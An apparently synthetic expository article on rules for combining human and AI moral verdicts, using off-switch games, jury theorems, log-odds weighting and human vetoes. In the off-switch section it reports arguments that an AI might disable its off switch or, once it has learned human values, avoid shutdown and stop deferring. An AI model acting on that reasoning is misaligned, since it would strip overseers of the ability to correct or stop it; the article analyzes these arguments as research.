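# Combining human and AI moral judgments when the AI is the more reliable judge

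## What is the difference between following the better judge and combining both?

When a person and an AI system both judge the same moral question, someone has to turn their two verdicts into one decision. As long as the person is the more accurate judge, it is easy to defend the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and the person decides. The choice is harder when the AI has become more accurate than the people who oversee it. One option is to let the AI decide alone. Another is to use a rule that combines both verdicts. Mathematicians have studied such rules for juries, statisticians for forecasts, and AI researchers for teams of people and machines.

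A judge's reliability is the probability that its verdict on a question is correct. On a moral question, "correct" can mean agreeing with a moral truth that holds regardless of what anyone believes, or agreeing with what a specified group of people would conclude given full information and time to reflect. A reliability figure is meaningful only once one of these definitions is chosen, and the same judge can score differently under each.

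A single-judge rule always follows the more reliable judge. A joint rule is any fixed way of turning a human judgment and an AI judgment into one decision.

### Deferring or acting alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI that can defer. A robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a human, U. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or wait for the human to either allow the action or press the off switch. The robot's only goal is to maximize the human's utility. The human knows U but cannot simply write it down for the robot.

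Suppose the human is rational, meaning she allows the action exactly when U is not negative. Then waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because she blocks the bad actions and allows the good ones.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking outright has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first and Alice makes no mistakes, she says yes with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident, with values from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.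 The gain from deferring drops from 8 to 0.5, even though Alice still makes no mistakes.

If she sometimes makes mistakes, she may block a good booking or let a bad one through. Say she answers correctly with probability h, whether the booking is good or bad. In Neth's version, Rob mishears some of her answers over a noisy channel, but the arithmetic is the same. For the unsure Rob, asking is worth 18h − 8(1 − h), which is more than 10 only if h is above 0.69. For the confident Rob, asking is worth 40.5h − 0.5(1 − h), which is more than 40 only if h is above 0.988. So when Rob is 60% sure, he should ask anyone who is right 70% of the time, but when he is 90% sure, he should ask only someone who is almost never wrong.

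The second bar is that high partly because a bad booking would do so little harm. The result is simpler when the stakes are equal. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a human who picks the better option with a fixed probability h, and the AI's decision to act or wait for her depends on its confidence in itself and in her. If a good action is worth +1 and a bad one −1, and the AI is right to act with probability c, then acting is worth 2c − 1 and waiting is worth c + h − 1. Waiting is therefore better exactly when h is greater than c, meaning that she is the more reliable judge.

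Unequal stakes can change whether to follow the AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time (c = 0.9), the human is right 80% of the time (h = 0.8), and the AI favors acting while the human objects, waiting is still better when a bad action would do more than 2.25 times as much harm as a good one would do good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give the trade-off for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is

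Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action through, as a function of U, so its slope π′ measures how closely her choices follow U. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. The first term is what it gains because her press carries information, and this gain shrinks as σ² shrinks. A robot with no uncertainty has only the loss, so it waits only for a human who never overrides it wrongly. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because it's clear what the car should do and the toddler's judgment is poor. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) derives a matching condition in a different way. If the human is imperfectly rational,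 the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

That game has a single move, whereas in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) the human gives a long series of orders. The robot treats each order as noisy evidence of what she wants and takes the action that its current estimate ranks highest, even if she ordered a different one. Its "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward it can expect compared with obeying every order. Milli and colleagues prove that the best such robot never does worse than an obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the human is rational. The more she errs, the larger the advantage in the long run, but the longer it takes to appear, because her orders are poorer evidence. Eventually the robot follows an order only when the order is the best action.

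The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what she might care about. In simulations where the model left out features that mattered to her, the robot could do worse than if it had simply obeyed. Extra features did no lasting harm. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now and aim for selective obedience in the long term, which seems fair, since nobody is likely to have the full list of features.

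But nothing in these models keeps the human involved permanently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that in their game the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the goal. Given another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. The page *updated deference* on the forum LessWrong goes further, arguing that an AI that has learned all it can about human values by observing people has no remaining reason to defer to them, and that an AI that foresees this already has a reason to avoid shutdown.

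### Where the errors fall

The equal-stakes rule compares two averages, c and h. It doesn't ask whether the weaker judge has something that the stronger one lacks.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) model a human and an AI who each see only part of the situation. They prove that if one of them knows everything the other knows, that one can decide alone at no loss. When each knows something the other doesn't, deciding alone can be a mistake.

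In their example, an AI has some code that will delete files on the human's computer. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy code (made for 1.0) or modern code (made for 2.0). All four pairings are equally likely. Legacy code yields +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code yields −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the machine, and +5 on version 2.0. Not running the code yields 0. If the AI never asks the human, it can average at most 0.5. If it always asks, and the human decides from the version alone, they average 1. The best policy is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and to ask about modern code, which the human then allows only on version 2.0. That averages 1.75, against 2 for someone who knew both the version and the type of code. So although the human is the better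 judge, averaging 1 to the AI's 0.5, the pair does best when the AI sometimes acts without asking her.

Suppose an AI and a human answer 100 yes-or-no moral questions. Both are right on 75, only the AI on 15, only the human on 5, and neither on 5, so the AI scores 90 and the human 80. Choosing the human's verdict over the AI's can only help on the five questions that she alone gets right. A rule that picked the right judge whenever at least one was right would score 95. Nobody can run such a rule, because it would require knowing the answers, but 95 is the highest score possible from choosing between the two verdicts.

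Those five questions depend on the error correlation, which is how much more often the two judges are wrong on the same questions than chance would produce. The usual measure is the coefficient phi (φ). Multiply the two cells where the judges fare alike, subtract the product of the two cells where they differ, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals (AI right, AI wrong, human right, human wrong):

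φ = (75 × 5 − 15 × 5) / √(90 × 10 × 80 × 20) = 300 / 1200 = 0.25

A phi of 0 means that the errors are independent. The same two judges, with the same reliabilities, can have quite different values:

| How the errors fall | Both right | Only AI right | Only human right | Neither right | φ | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 75 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 95 |
| Independent errors | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 98 |
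| Human wrong wherever the AI is | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.67 | 90 |

For these reliabilities, the ceiling is (98 − 12φ)%. In the bottom row, the human is still right 80% of the time, but choosing her judgment over the AI's can never help.

Complementarity means that a combination is more accurate than its better member alone. In the example, the team must therefore score above 90, so a team that scores 87 does better than the human but does not achieve complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states the same condition in terms of loss, requiring the team's loss to be lower than both the human's and the AI's. Complementarity is a yes-or-no property, so a gain of a tenth of a point counts.

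Measured tables of this kind exist, though not for moral questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results on 952 test items. The AI and the human majority were both right on 390, only the AI on 266, only the human majority on 85, and neither on 211. That makes phi about 0.28, close to the invented example. The AI scored 68.9%, the humans 49.9%, and a perfect selector would have scored 77.8%. The actual hybrid, which sorted items by two thresholds, scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone out of a possible 8.9. A second table, in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), compares a fine-tuned AI ensemble with a majority of senior experts on 89 items. The counts, in the same order, are 24, 32, 13 and 20, which puts phi at only 0.03, so the errors were nearly independent. The AI scored 62.9%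 and a perfect selector would have scored 77.5%, but the paper calls that figure a retrospective bound that specifies no usable rule.

Low error correlation is therefore necessary for a large gain but far from sufficient, and it may be hard to achieve. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions the error correlation must meet for collaboration to help, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompts meant to make the correlation negative had little effect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers a human who takes AI advice without noticing that both partly rely on the same information. As the overlap grows, the assisted human outperforms both the AI and the unassisted human over a narrower range of AI ability. Above that range, the best policy is to bypass the human, the same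 conclusion as in the off-switch game.

### The available joint rules

In the example, a rule that uses only the two verdicts, and treats yes and no alike, cannot score more than 90. The judges agree on 80 questions, so the rule only has to choose between them on the other 20. The AI is right on 15 of those, so always siding with the AI gives 90, tossing a coin gives 85 on average, and always siding with the human gives 80. A joint rule needs further information to score above 90, and joint rules differ in what information they use.

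- A weighted vote uses each judge's track record. The best weight for independent judges is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is reliability, which comes to 2.2 for this AI and 1.4 for this human. With only two judges the heavier one always wins, so the rule collapses into following the AI.
- Confidence pooling uses how sure each judge is. If the AI gives "yes" a 60% chance and the human gives it 5%, a plain average puts it at 32.5% and the human's answer wins.
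- A veto uses the direction of the disagreement: the AI may act only if the human also approves. Suppose that on 6 of the 20 disputed questions the AI approves and the human objects, and that she is right on 4 of those. Letting her block those actions, and following the AI everywhere else, scores 92.
- Allocation by case uses the type of question. Suppose that 4 of the human's 5 lone successes, and only 1 of the AI's 15, concern some recognisable subject. Handing her that subject scores 93.
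- A split by premise takes part of the reasoning from each judge. This usually means the facts from the AI and the values from the human.

Only the last of these can get a yes-or-no question right when both judges get it wrong. Say a hospital has one dose left and must decide whether to give it to patient A instead of patient B, who arrived first. Suppose the right answer is yes, because A would benefit more and benefit should decide. The AI correctly predicts that A would benefit more but thinks order of arrival should decide, so it answers no. The human thinks benefit should decide but wrongly expects B to benefit more, so she also answers no. Combining the AI's prediction with the human's view of what should decide gives yes.

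So the ceiling of 95 applies only to rules that pick one of the two verdicts. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the same distinction between reliance, where the output has to match the human's prediction or the AI's, and combinations whose output may match neither. On graded questions, a combination can be better than both judges without using any premises. If the right compensation for some injury is 20,000 dollars, and one judge proposes 10,000 and the other 30,000, the average is exactly right although both judges are wrong.

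## When is following the single most reliable judge the best rule?

When an AI with 90% reliability and a human with 80% reliability disagree, a weighted vote always matches the AI's judgment, so the vote adds nothing. With a second human, the vote can overrule the AI, and the mathematics of juries and committees shows exactly when it does.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the starting point in 1785. Suppose N jurors (N is odd) vote on a question with two possible answers, and each juror picks the right one with probability p. The majority is right when at least m = (N + 1)/2 jurors are, and the probability of that is

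P(N) = Σ C(N, h) pʰ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʰ, summed from h = m to h = N

where C(N, h) is the number of ways to choose h jurors out of N. If p is above one half, P(N) rises as the jury grows and approaches certainty. If p is below one half, P(N) falls toward zero, so a large jury of people who are usually wrong is almost sure to be wrong. For jurors who are right 80% of the time, Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give 0.896 for three jurors and 0.967 for seven. Five jurors reach 0.942, so five such humans voting among themselves would already do better than an AI that is right 90% of the time.

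Grofman, Owen and Feld, in *13 theorems in search of truth*, list what the theorem assumes:

- The jurors' choices are independent of one another.
- All jurors are equally reliable.
- A simple majority decides.
- There are exactly two alternatives, and only one is correct.
- Before anyone votes, each alternative is equally likely to be the correct one.

An AI that is more reliable than its overseers violates the second assumption. The fourth is also doubtful for moral questions, which may not have a single correct answer. Shapley and Grofman suggest that where no independent answer exists, "correct" can mean whatever the majority of an infinitely large population would choose. The theory then describes how well a small group represents that majority. They don't intend this for people whose preferences differ so deeply that they couldn't agree on the criteria even in principle, though they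 think many apparent disagreements about ends are really about consequences.

We also can't assume that each juror is right more than half the time. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, examines how likely the theorem's conclusion is when the voters' reliability is unknown. If their reliabilities come from a distribution centered on one half, there is zero probability that the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Evidence that people are usually right about the kind of question at hand would change this result, as would giving more weight to better voters.

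### Weighting judges by log-odds

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) derives the best weights for independent judges of unequal reliability. Shapley and Grofman separately found the same weights, then learned that the result was already known in pattern recognition and automata theory. It follows from Bayes' rule in a few lines.

Take the question of whether some action is right, with yes and no equally likely at the outset. Judge i answers correctly with probability pᵢ, whichever answer is true. If she says yes, she had probability pᵢ of saying so if the truth is yes, and 1 − pᵢ if the truth is no. Her yes therefore multiplies the odds in favor of yes by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and her no divides them by the same number. Because the judges are independent, the factors multiply:

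odds of yes = (product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over judges who say yes) ÷ (the same product over judges who say no)

The group should answer yes when these odds are above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the group should answer yes when the total weight of the yes side is larger, where each judge's weight is

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the human 80%, no rule that uses only their verdicts can do better than following the AI, because its answer is more likely to be true whatever the human says. The odds of being right are 9 to 1 for the AI and 4 to 1 for the human. When the AI says yes and the human says no, the odds of yes are therefore 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%.

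A judge's weight depends only on her own reliability, which Shapley and Grofman call quite counterintuitive, but her influence also depends on the others in the group. In their first example, two judges are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. The group is right 90% of the time if it follows one of the better judges, 87.7% if it takes a simple majority of all five, and 92.7% if it uses log-odds weights. Under those weights, the two better judges decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

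In their second example, three judges have reliabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the third should decide alone. If the first judge improves to 0.65, a simple majority of the three becomes the best rule. The judges' weights change smoothly with their reliabilities, but a small group has only a limited number of possible voting rules, so a small change in reliability can switch which rule is best.

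The formula gives zero weight to a judge who is right only as often as a coin flip. A judge who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so the group should count her vote for the opposite side. Romaniega Sancho regards negative weights as mathematically optimal but awkward in a real election, and instead studies weights that never drop below one. Negative weights would be at least as awkward in a committee of overseers, who would presumably reject a rule that counted their "no" as a "yes".

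### When the top judge should decide alone

The hardest case for the single-judge rule is the one in which the best judge stands alone against everyone else. If her weight exceeds the sum of all the other weights, she should prevail even then, and so in every milder disagreement too. If it doesn't, there is at least one pattern of votes on which following her means choosing the less likely answer. With yes and no on an equal footing, the single-judge rule is therefore optimal exactly when

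w₁ > w₂ + w₃ + … + wₙ

Following the single most reliable judge is the best rule when that judge's odds of being right, p/(1 − p), exceed the product of everyone else's odds. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) states this as a corollary of a more general result.

With only two judges, following the more reliable one is always the best rule, even if their errors are not independent. The gap between their reliabilities equals the share of questions that only the better judge gets right minus the share that only the weaker one gets right. So if the AI is at all more reliable, it is right more often than not when the two disagree.

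If an AI is right 90% of the time and two humans are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the best rule is to follow the AI unless both humans disagree with it. The two humans together have odds of 4 × 4 = 16 against the AI's 9, so when both disagree with the AI, they are right with probability 16/25, or 64%. Compared with always following the AI, this rule gains the 6.4% of questions where the AI is wrong and both humans are right (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8) and loses the 3.6% where the AI is right and both humans are wrong (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2). The net gain of 2.8 points raises accuracy from 90% to 92.8%.

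With three humans, two dissenters are not enough to overrule the AI, because the third human sides with it and the odds favor their side 36 to 16. When all three humans dissent, the odds favor them 64 to 9, and a rule that overrules the AI only in that case is right 94.4% of the time. For this AI, overruling improves accuracy only when the dissenters outnumber the humans who agree with it by at least two.

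| Humans at 80% | Majority of the humans alone (coin toss for ties) | AI at 90% plus the humans, best weights | Dissenters needed to overrule the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 90.0% | impossible |
| 2 | 80.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 94.4% | 3 |
| 4 | 89.6% | 95.7% | 3 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 96.8% | 4 |

So three humans, who as a group are slightly less reliable than the AI, still cut its errors from 10% to 5.6%.

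In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove a related result for simple majority voting. Adding two judges to a panel with an odd number of members improves it if the newcomers' log-odds weights sum to more than the weight of any existing member. For example, newcomers with reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.65 improve a panel of any odd size whose members all have reliability 0.70, even though they lower its average reliability. This is because the newcomers change the outcome only when the old panel splits by one vote and both of them side with the minority.

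The condition also implies that humans can be useful even when they are much less reliable than the AI. Two equally reliable humans can correct an AI that is right 90% of the time if each is right more than 75% of the time, because each human's odds of being right must exceed 3, the square root of the AI's odds of 9. If three humans must be unanimous, each needs to be right only about 67.5% of the time.

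If each human is 80% reliable, two of them cannot change the verdict once the AI's reliability passes 94.1% (odds of 16), and three cannot once it passes 98.5% (odds of 64). An AI at 99% has odds of 99, which is more than 64 but less than the 256 for four humans, so it should be overruled only when at least four more humans disagree with it than agree, as when four out of four or seven out of ten disagree.

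Even then, a panel of four humans would raise accuracy only from 99% to 99.25%. The panel would overrule the AI on about one question in 176 and be right 72% of the time when it did. The same panel would remove more than half of the errors of an AI that is 90% accurate. These figures also assume that the humans err independently. If their errors are correlated, they add much less.

### How often the condition holds

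Nitzan and Paroush used simulation to estimate how often the single-judge rule is optimal when judges' reliabilities are drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1. *Expert Rule Versus Majority Rule Under Partial Information, II* (Berend and Sapir, 2002) reports Nitzan and Paroush's result for five judges. The single-judge rule was optimal in 19.9% of draws and simple majority in only 2.2%. The rule that was optimal most often, in 22.9% of draws, gave the top judge two votes, the next three judges one vote each, and the weakest none. Under that rule, the top judge is outvoted only if the next three all disagree with her. This is also the best rule when the AI is 90% reliable and three humans are each 80% reliable.

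Berend and Sapir then varied the distribution. One parameter, α, controls its shape. Values below 1 make most judges barely better than a coin, 1 gives the uniform case, and values above 1 make strong judges more common. Sapir (1998), in *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence*, assumed instead that the log-odds weights follow an exponential distribution, and found an exact formula for n judges:

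probability that the single-judge rule is optimal = n / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The proof uses the fact that the exponential distribution is memoryless. The chance that a given judge's weight exceeds one other judge's is one half. If it does, the chance that it also exceeds the combined weight of that judge and a second is again one half, and so on through all n − 1 others. Her weight therefore exceeds the others' total with probability 1/2^(n−1). Any of the n judges could be the top one, so this probability is multiplied by n.

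| Number of judges | Mostly weak judges (α = 0.5) | Uniform (α = 1) | Mostly strong judges (α = 2) | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 68% | 48% | 75% |
| 5 | 48% | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| 7 | 23% | 5% | 0% | 11% |

The values in all four columns fall quickly as the group grows. The single-judge rule does best where most judges are unreliable, because one good judge is then much more reliable than the rest.

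Berend and Sapir warn that these percentages don't show which rule is better overall. A rule counts as optimal here only if it gets every pattern of votes right, including rare ones, so a rule can fail the test and still lose very little accuracy. The draws also take the top judge's reliability from the same range as everyone else's, whereas an AI that outperforms its overseers would probably do so by a wide margin. If two humans are drawn from the uniform range, the single-judge rule is optimal 43% of the time when the AI's reliability is fixed at 90%, and 87% of the time when it is fixed at 99%.

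### When the weights are estimates

These calculations all assume that the reliabilities are known, but in practice someone has to estimate them from a test. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study the case where each judge answers m test questions and gets k of them right. They compare several ways of turning these scores into weights, because without some assumption about how reliable judges tend to be, no voting rule is best for every possible set of true reliabilities.

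If a judge gets k of m test cases right, the obvious estimate of its weight puts the observed success rate into the log-odds formula, giving ln(k/(m − k)). A more cautious estimate is k/m − 1/2, which is roughly proportional to the log-odds for judges near 50% but gives too little weight to a very good judge. A third method assumes a prior distribution over reliabilities and updates it on the test results. With a flat prior, the weight is ln((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)), which is the best choice if the prior is accurate.

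The three weighting methods can give different answers about who should decide. Suppose an AI answers 20 out of 20 test questions correctly and two humans answer 16 out of 20 each. The obvious weight for the AI is infinite, so no number of humans could overrule it. With the flat prior, the AI's weight is ln 21, or 3.04, and each human's is 1.22, so overruling it takes three such humans. With the cautious weights, the AI has 0.5 and each human 0.3, so two are enough. An AI whose true reliability is 90% would get a perfect score on such a test by luck about 12% of the time, and the obvious method would then make it the sole judge.

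Berend and Kontorovich ran simulations with five judges who all took equally long tests. In one, they chose the reliabilities that were worst for the cautious weights, and the obvious weights were the best of the three once each judge had answered about 13 test questions. In the other, they drew reliabilities at random between 0 and 1, and the obvious weights needed about 60 questions on average to overtake the cautious ones. The weights based on the prior were the best throughout the second simulation, which is unsurprising because the reliabilities were drawn from that prior.

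Small errors in the weights often do no harm, because many different sets of weights produce the same decisions. Shapley and Grofman note that in their group of five, weights of 0.26 and 0.16 select the same winners as weights of 0.47 and 0.02. Small errors matter more near a threshold. Two humans who are each 80% reliable should be able to overrule an AI together only if its reliability is below 94.1%. If the AI gets 90 out of 100 test questions right, its true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. Letting the humans overrule it lowers accuracy by 1.3 points if its true reliability is 96%, while not letting them lowers accuracy by 2.8 points if it is 90%. On these numbers it's better to err on the side of letting them overrule it, but both calculations depend on test questions with accepted answers, and moral questions rarely have accepted answers.

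### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far a wrongful action and a needless refusal have counted as equally bad. Nitzan and Paroush's 1984 theorem drops that assumption. Let a be the probability, before anyone gives a verdict, that the action is right. Let G be what a needless refusal loses, and H what a wrongful act costs, both measured against the correct choice. The group should act when the expected gain exceeds the expected harm:

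a × G × (probability of these verdicts if acting is right) > (1 − a) × H × (probability of these verdicts if acting is wrong)

Taking logarithms as before, and writing xᵢ = +1 for a judge who approves and −1 for one who objects, the rule is to act when

Σ wᵢxᵢ + ln(a/(1 − a)) + ln(G/H) > 0

The judges keep their log-odds weights. The two added terms act as a fixed vote, which leans toward refusal when most proposals are wrong or when wrongful acts do serious harm. If this vote outweighs all the judges combined, the group should make the same decision every time, whatever the judges conclude.

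For the AI at 90% and one human at 80%, with a at one half and independent errors, the best rule depends only on the ratio H/G:

| Harm of a wrongful act ÷ loss from a needless refusal | Best rule |
|---|---|
| below 1/36 | always act |
| 1/36 to 4/9 | act if either approves |
| 4/9 to 2.25 | follow the AI |
| 2.25 to 36 | act only if both approve |
| above 36 | never act |

Following the AI alone is best only when the ratio of the harm from a wrongful act to the harm from a needless refusal falls in a middle range. In the off-switch model with unequal stakes, the upper limit of that range is 2.25, which is the AI's odds of being right divided by the human's. Following the human alone is never best. When the ratio is above 2.25, the best rule is to act only if both approve, which gives the human a veto over the AI's actions.

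The example of 100 questions shows what such a veto does when the judges' errors are correlated. Suppose the AI proposes to act every time and is right on 90 of the 100. The human objects to 20 of these actions, of which 15 were right and 5 were wrong. She approves the other 5 wrong actions, so both judges err on those.

Her veto therefore stops 5 wrongful acts and 15 right ones. It is worthwhile only if 5H is greater than 15G, so a wrongful act must be more than three times as bad as a needless refusal. If their errors were independent, she would stop 8 wrongful acts and 18 right ones, which gives the break-even ratio of 2.25 again. If she is wrong wherever the AI is, she stops no wrongful acts and 10 right ones, and no ratio can justify the veto. For these two reliabilities the break-even ratio is (18 − 12φ)/(8 − 12φ), which reaches 6 at a φ of 0.5.

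The veto lowers the accuracy score from 90 to 80, but accuracy counts all errors equally, and the veto changes which errors occur. It reduces wrongful acts from 10 to 5 and increases needless refusals from 0 to 15. If a wrongful act does 5 units of harm and a needless refusal does 1, the veto reduces total harm from 50 to 40, even though it doubles the number of errors.

The case for a human veto weakens as the AI becomes more reliable. If the human is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, a veto breaks even when acting wrongly is 4.75 times as bad as wrongly holding back. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that ratio rises to 24.75. A veto over a very reliable AI makes sense for actions that would be disastrous if wrong and would do little harm to forgo, but it is hard to defend for routine ones.

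Whether a human veto improves on following the AI alone also depends on the share of proposed actions that are right. Suppose that only 200 of 1,000 proposed actions are right, and that the two judges err independently. The AI approves 180 of the right actions and 80 of the wrong ones. The human then vetoes 36 of those 180 and 64 of those 80, which raises accuracy from 90% to 92.8%. The veto therefore helps even if blocking a right action is as bad as allowing a wrong one. Under these assumptions, it improves accuracy whenever fewer than about 31% of proposed actions are right.

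### One approval or two

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) study the same trade-off for organizations that accept or reject projects. Their judges are equally able, and the organization chooses how many of them must approve a project. Requiring more approvals lets fewer bad projects through but blocks more good ones.

With two judges at 80%, requiring a single approval lets through 96% of good projects and 36% of bad ones. Requiring both approvals lets through 64% of good projects and 4% of bad ones, a drop of 32 percentage points for each. If good and bad projects are equally common, requiring both is therefore better whenever a bad project does more harm than a good one does good. The break-even ratio of harm to benefit is 1 for equal judges, so the AI's ratio of 2.25 comes entirely from its being the better judge.

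For larger committees, Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of approvals to require rises with the size of the committee, but by less than one for each added member. They also consider the cost of evaluation. Every member of a committee examines every project, while in what they call a hierarchy, the second judge sees only the projects the first has approved. This accepts the same projects as a two-member committee that requires both approvals, but the second judge does less work. A human veto over an AI has this form if the human reviews only the actions the AI proposes.

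Their model also gives each judge two error rates, one for rejecting good projects and one for approving bad ones, where Nitzan and Paroush assume a single reliability that holds in both cases. These two rates can matter more than overall reliability. Suppose an AI that is 90% reliable judges 2,000 actions, half of them right, and approves 900 right ones and 100 wrong ones. A human who is 80% reliable on both kinds would object to 180 of the right ones and 80 of the wrong ones, so her veto would lower accuracy. A more permissive human, who approves 95% of right actions but catches only half of the wrong ones, is just 72.5% reliable overall. But she would object to 45 of the right ones and 50 of the wrong ones, so her veto would raise accuracy slightly, even if both kinds of error are equally bad. Assuming both humans report what they really think, the more reliable one can therefore be the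 worse choice to hold a veto, and anyone choosing between them needs to know how often each one objects to right actions.

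## How much can a less accurate human add when both judges state their confidence?

A vote records each judge's answer but not how sure the judge was. With one AI at 90% reliability and one human at 80%, that omission makes the human's vote useless. But in some of their disagreements the AI is hesitant and the human is certain, and the human may then be more likely to be right.

Suppose the AI states a confidence of 95% on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and 70% on the other 20, while the human states 90% on 60 questions and 65% on 40. Suppose both are also calibrated, so a judge who states 90% is right 90% of the time. The AI is then right on 76 + 14 = 90 questions and the human on 54 + 26 = 80. If the human's 90% answers are spread evenly, 12 of them fall among the 20 questions where the AI states 70%. On those 12, the AI gets 8.4 right on average and the human gets 10.8. Following whichever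 judge is more confident therefore raises the expected total from 90 to 92.4.

The extra 2.4 points come entirely from those 12 questions. If all 60 of her confident answers were on the 80 questions where the AI is also confident, she would have none on the questions the AI doubts, and the score would stay at 90. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives the same two requirements for teams of humans and language models: confidence that tracks accuracy, and errors on different questions.

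### Adding up log-odds

The log-odds weights for voting use each judge's average reliability. When judges state their confidence, the same argument from Bayes' rule applies to the odds each judge gives on the case at hand. If yes and no start out equally likely and the judges' evidence is independent, the pooled odds of yes are the product of the two judges' odds, so their log-odds add.

If the AI and the human each give "yes" an 80% chance, log-odds pooling multiplies their odds (4 × 4 = 16), which gives about 94%. A plain average gives 80%. The log-odds result is higher because two independent pieces of evidence for the same answer are stronger than one. When the two judges have equal weight, both methods give results on the same side of 50%, so they can lead to different decisions only when the stakes are unequal. If a wrongful act does five times as much harm as a needless refusal, the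 group should act only if the probability of "yes" is above 83%. It would then act under log-odds pooling and refuse under a plain average.

Multiplying the judges' odds counts any information they share twice. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of proposed actions of some kind are right, and neither judge has learned anything more about this one. Both state 90%, and multiplying their odds of 9 to 1 gives 81 to 1, or 98.8%. Dividing once by the shared starting odds brings the answer back to 90%. It is harder to correct for shared information that nobody can list, such as what both judges learned from the same books, because that requires estimating how strongly their errors are correlated.

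### The Bates–Granger weight

Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, basing the weights on each set's past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reports that most forecasters trace the field to Bates and Granger's work and to Reid's studies from the same years, though a few earlier studies exist.

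Take a graded moral question, such as how much compensation an injured person should receive. The AI's estimate is yA and the human's is yH. Both are unbiased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average. Their errors have standard deviations sA and sH, and r is the correlation between those errors. (This is an ordinary correlation between amounts, whereas phi counts right and wrong verdicts.) Give the human a weight of w and the AI the rest:

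combined estimate = w·yH + (1 − w)·yA

The variance of its error is

w²sH² + (1 − w)²sA² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sA·sH

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (sA² − r·sA·sH) / (sA² + sH² − 2r·sA·sH)

and the error variance at that weight is

sA²sH²(1 − r²) / (sA² + sH² − 2r·sA·sH)

Let the AI's typical error be 1 and the human's 1.5. The AI alone has an error variance of 1.

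| Correlation r | Human's best weight | Error variance of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.64 | 0.78 |

A human whose errors are 1.5 times as large as the AI's can cut the error variance by 13%, compared with using the AI alone, if the correlation between their errors is 0.3. The best weight on her estimate falls to zero when the correlation reaches the ratio of the AI's error size to hers, which is 0.67 here. This happens, for example, when her estimate equals the AI's plus independent noise. An overseer who looks at the AI's figure first and then adjusts it haphazardly produces this kind of estimate, and ignoring it loses no accuracy.

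The formula assumes that neither judge is biased, and it can't correct a bias that both share. If both judges set every award 3,000 dollars too high, the combined award is also 3,000 dollars too high, because the weights add up to one.

### When the best rule subtracts the human's view

The human's weight is negative when r is above 0.67. At r = 0.9, if the AI proposes $20,000 and the human $24,000, the best combination is about $17,500, lower than either figure.

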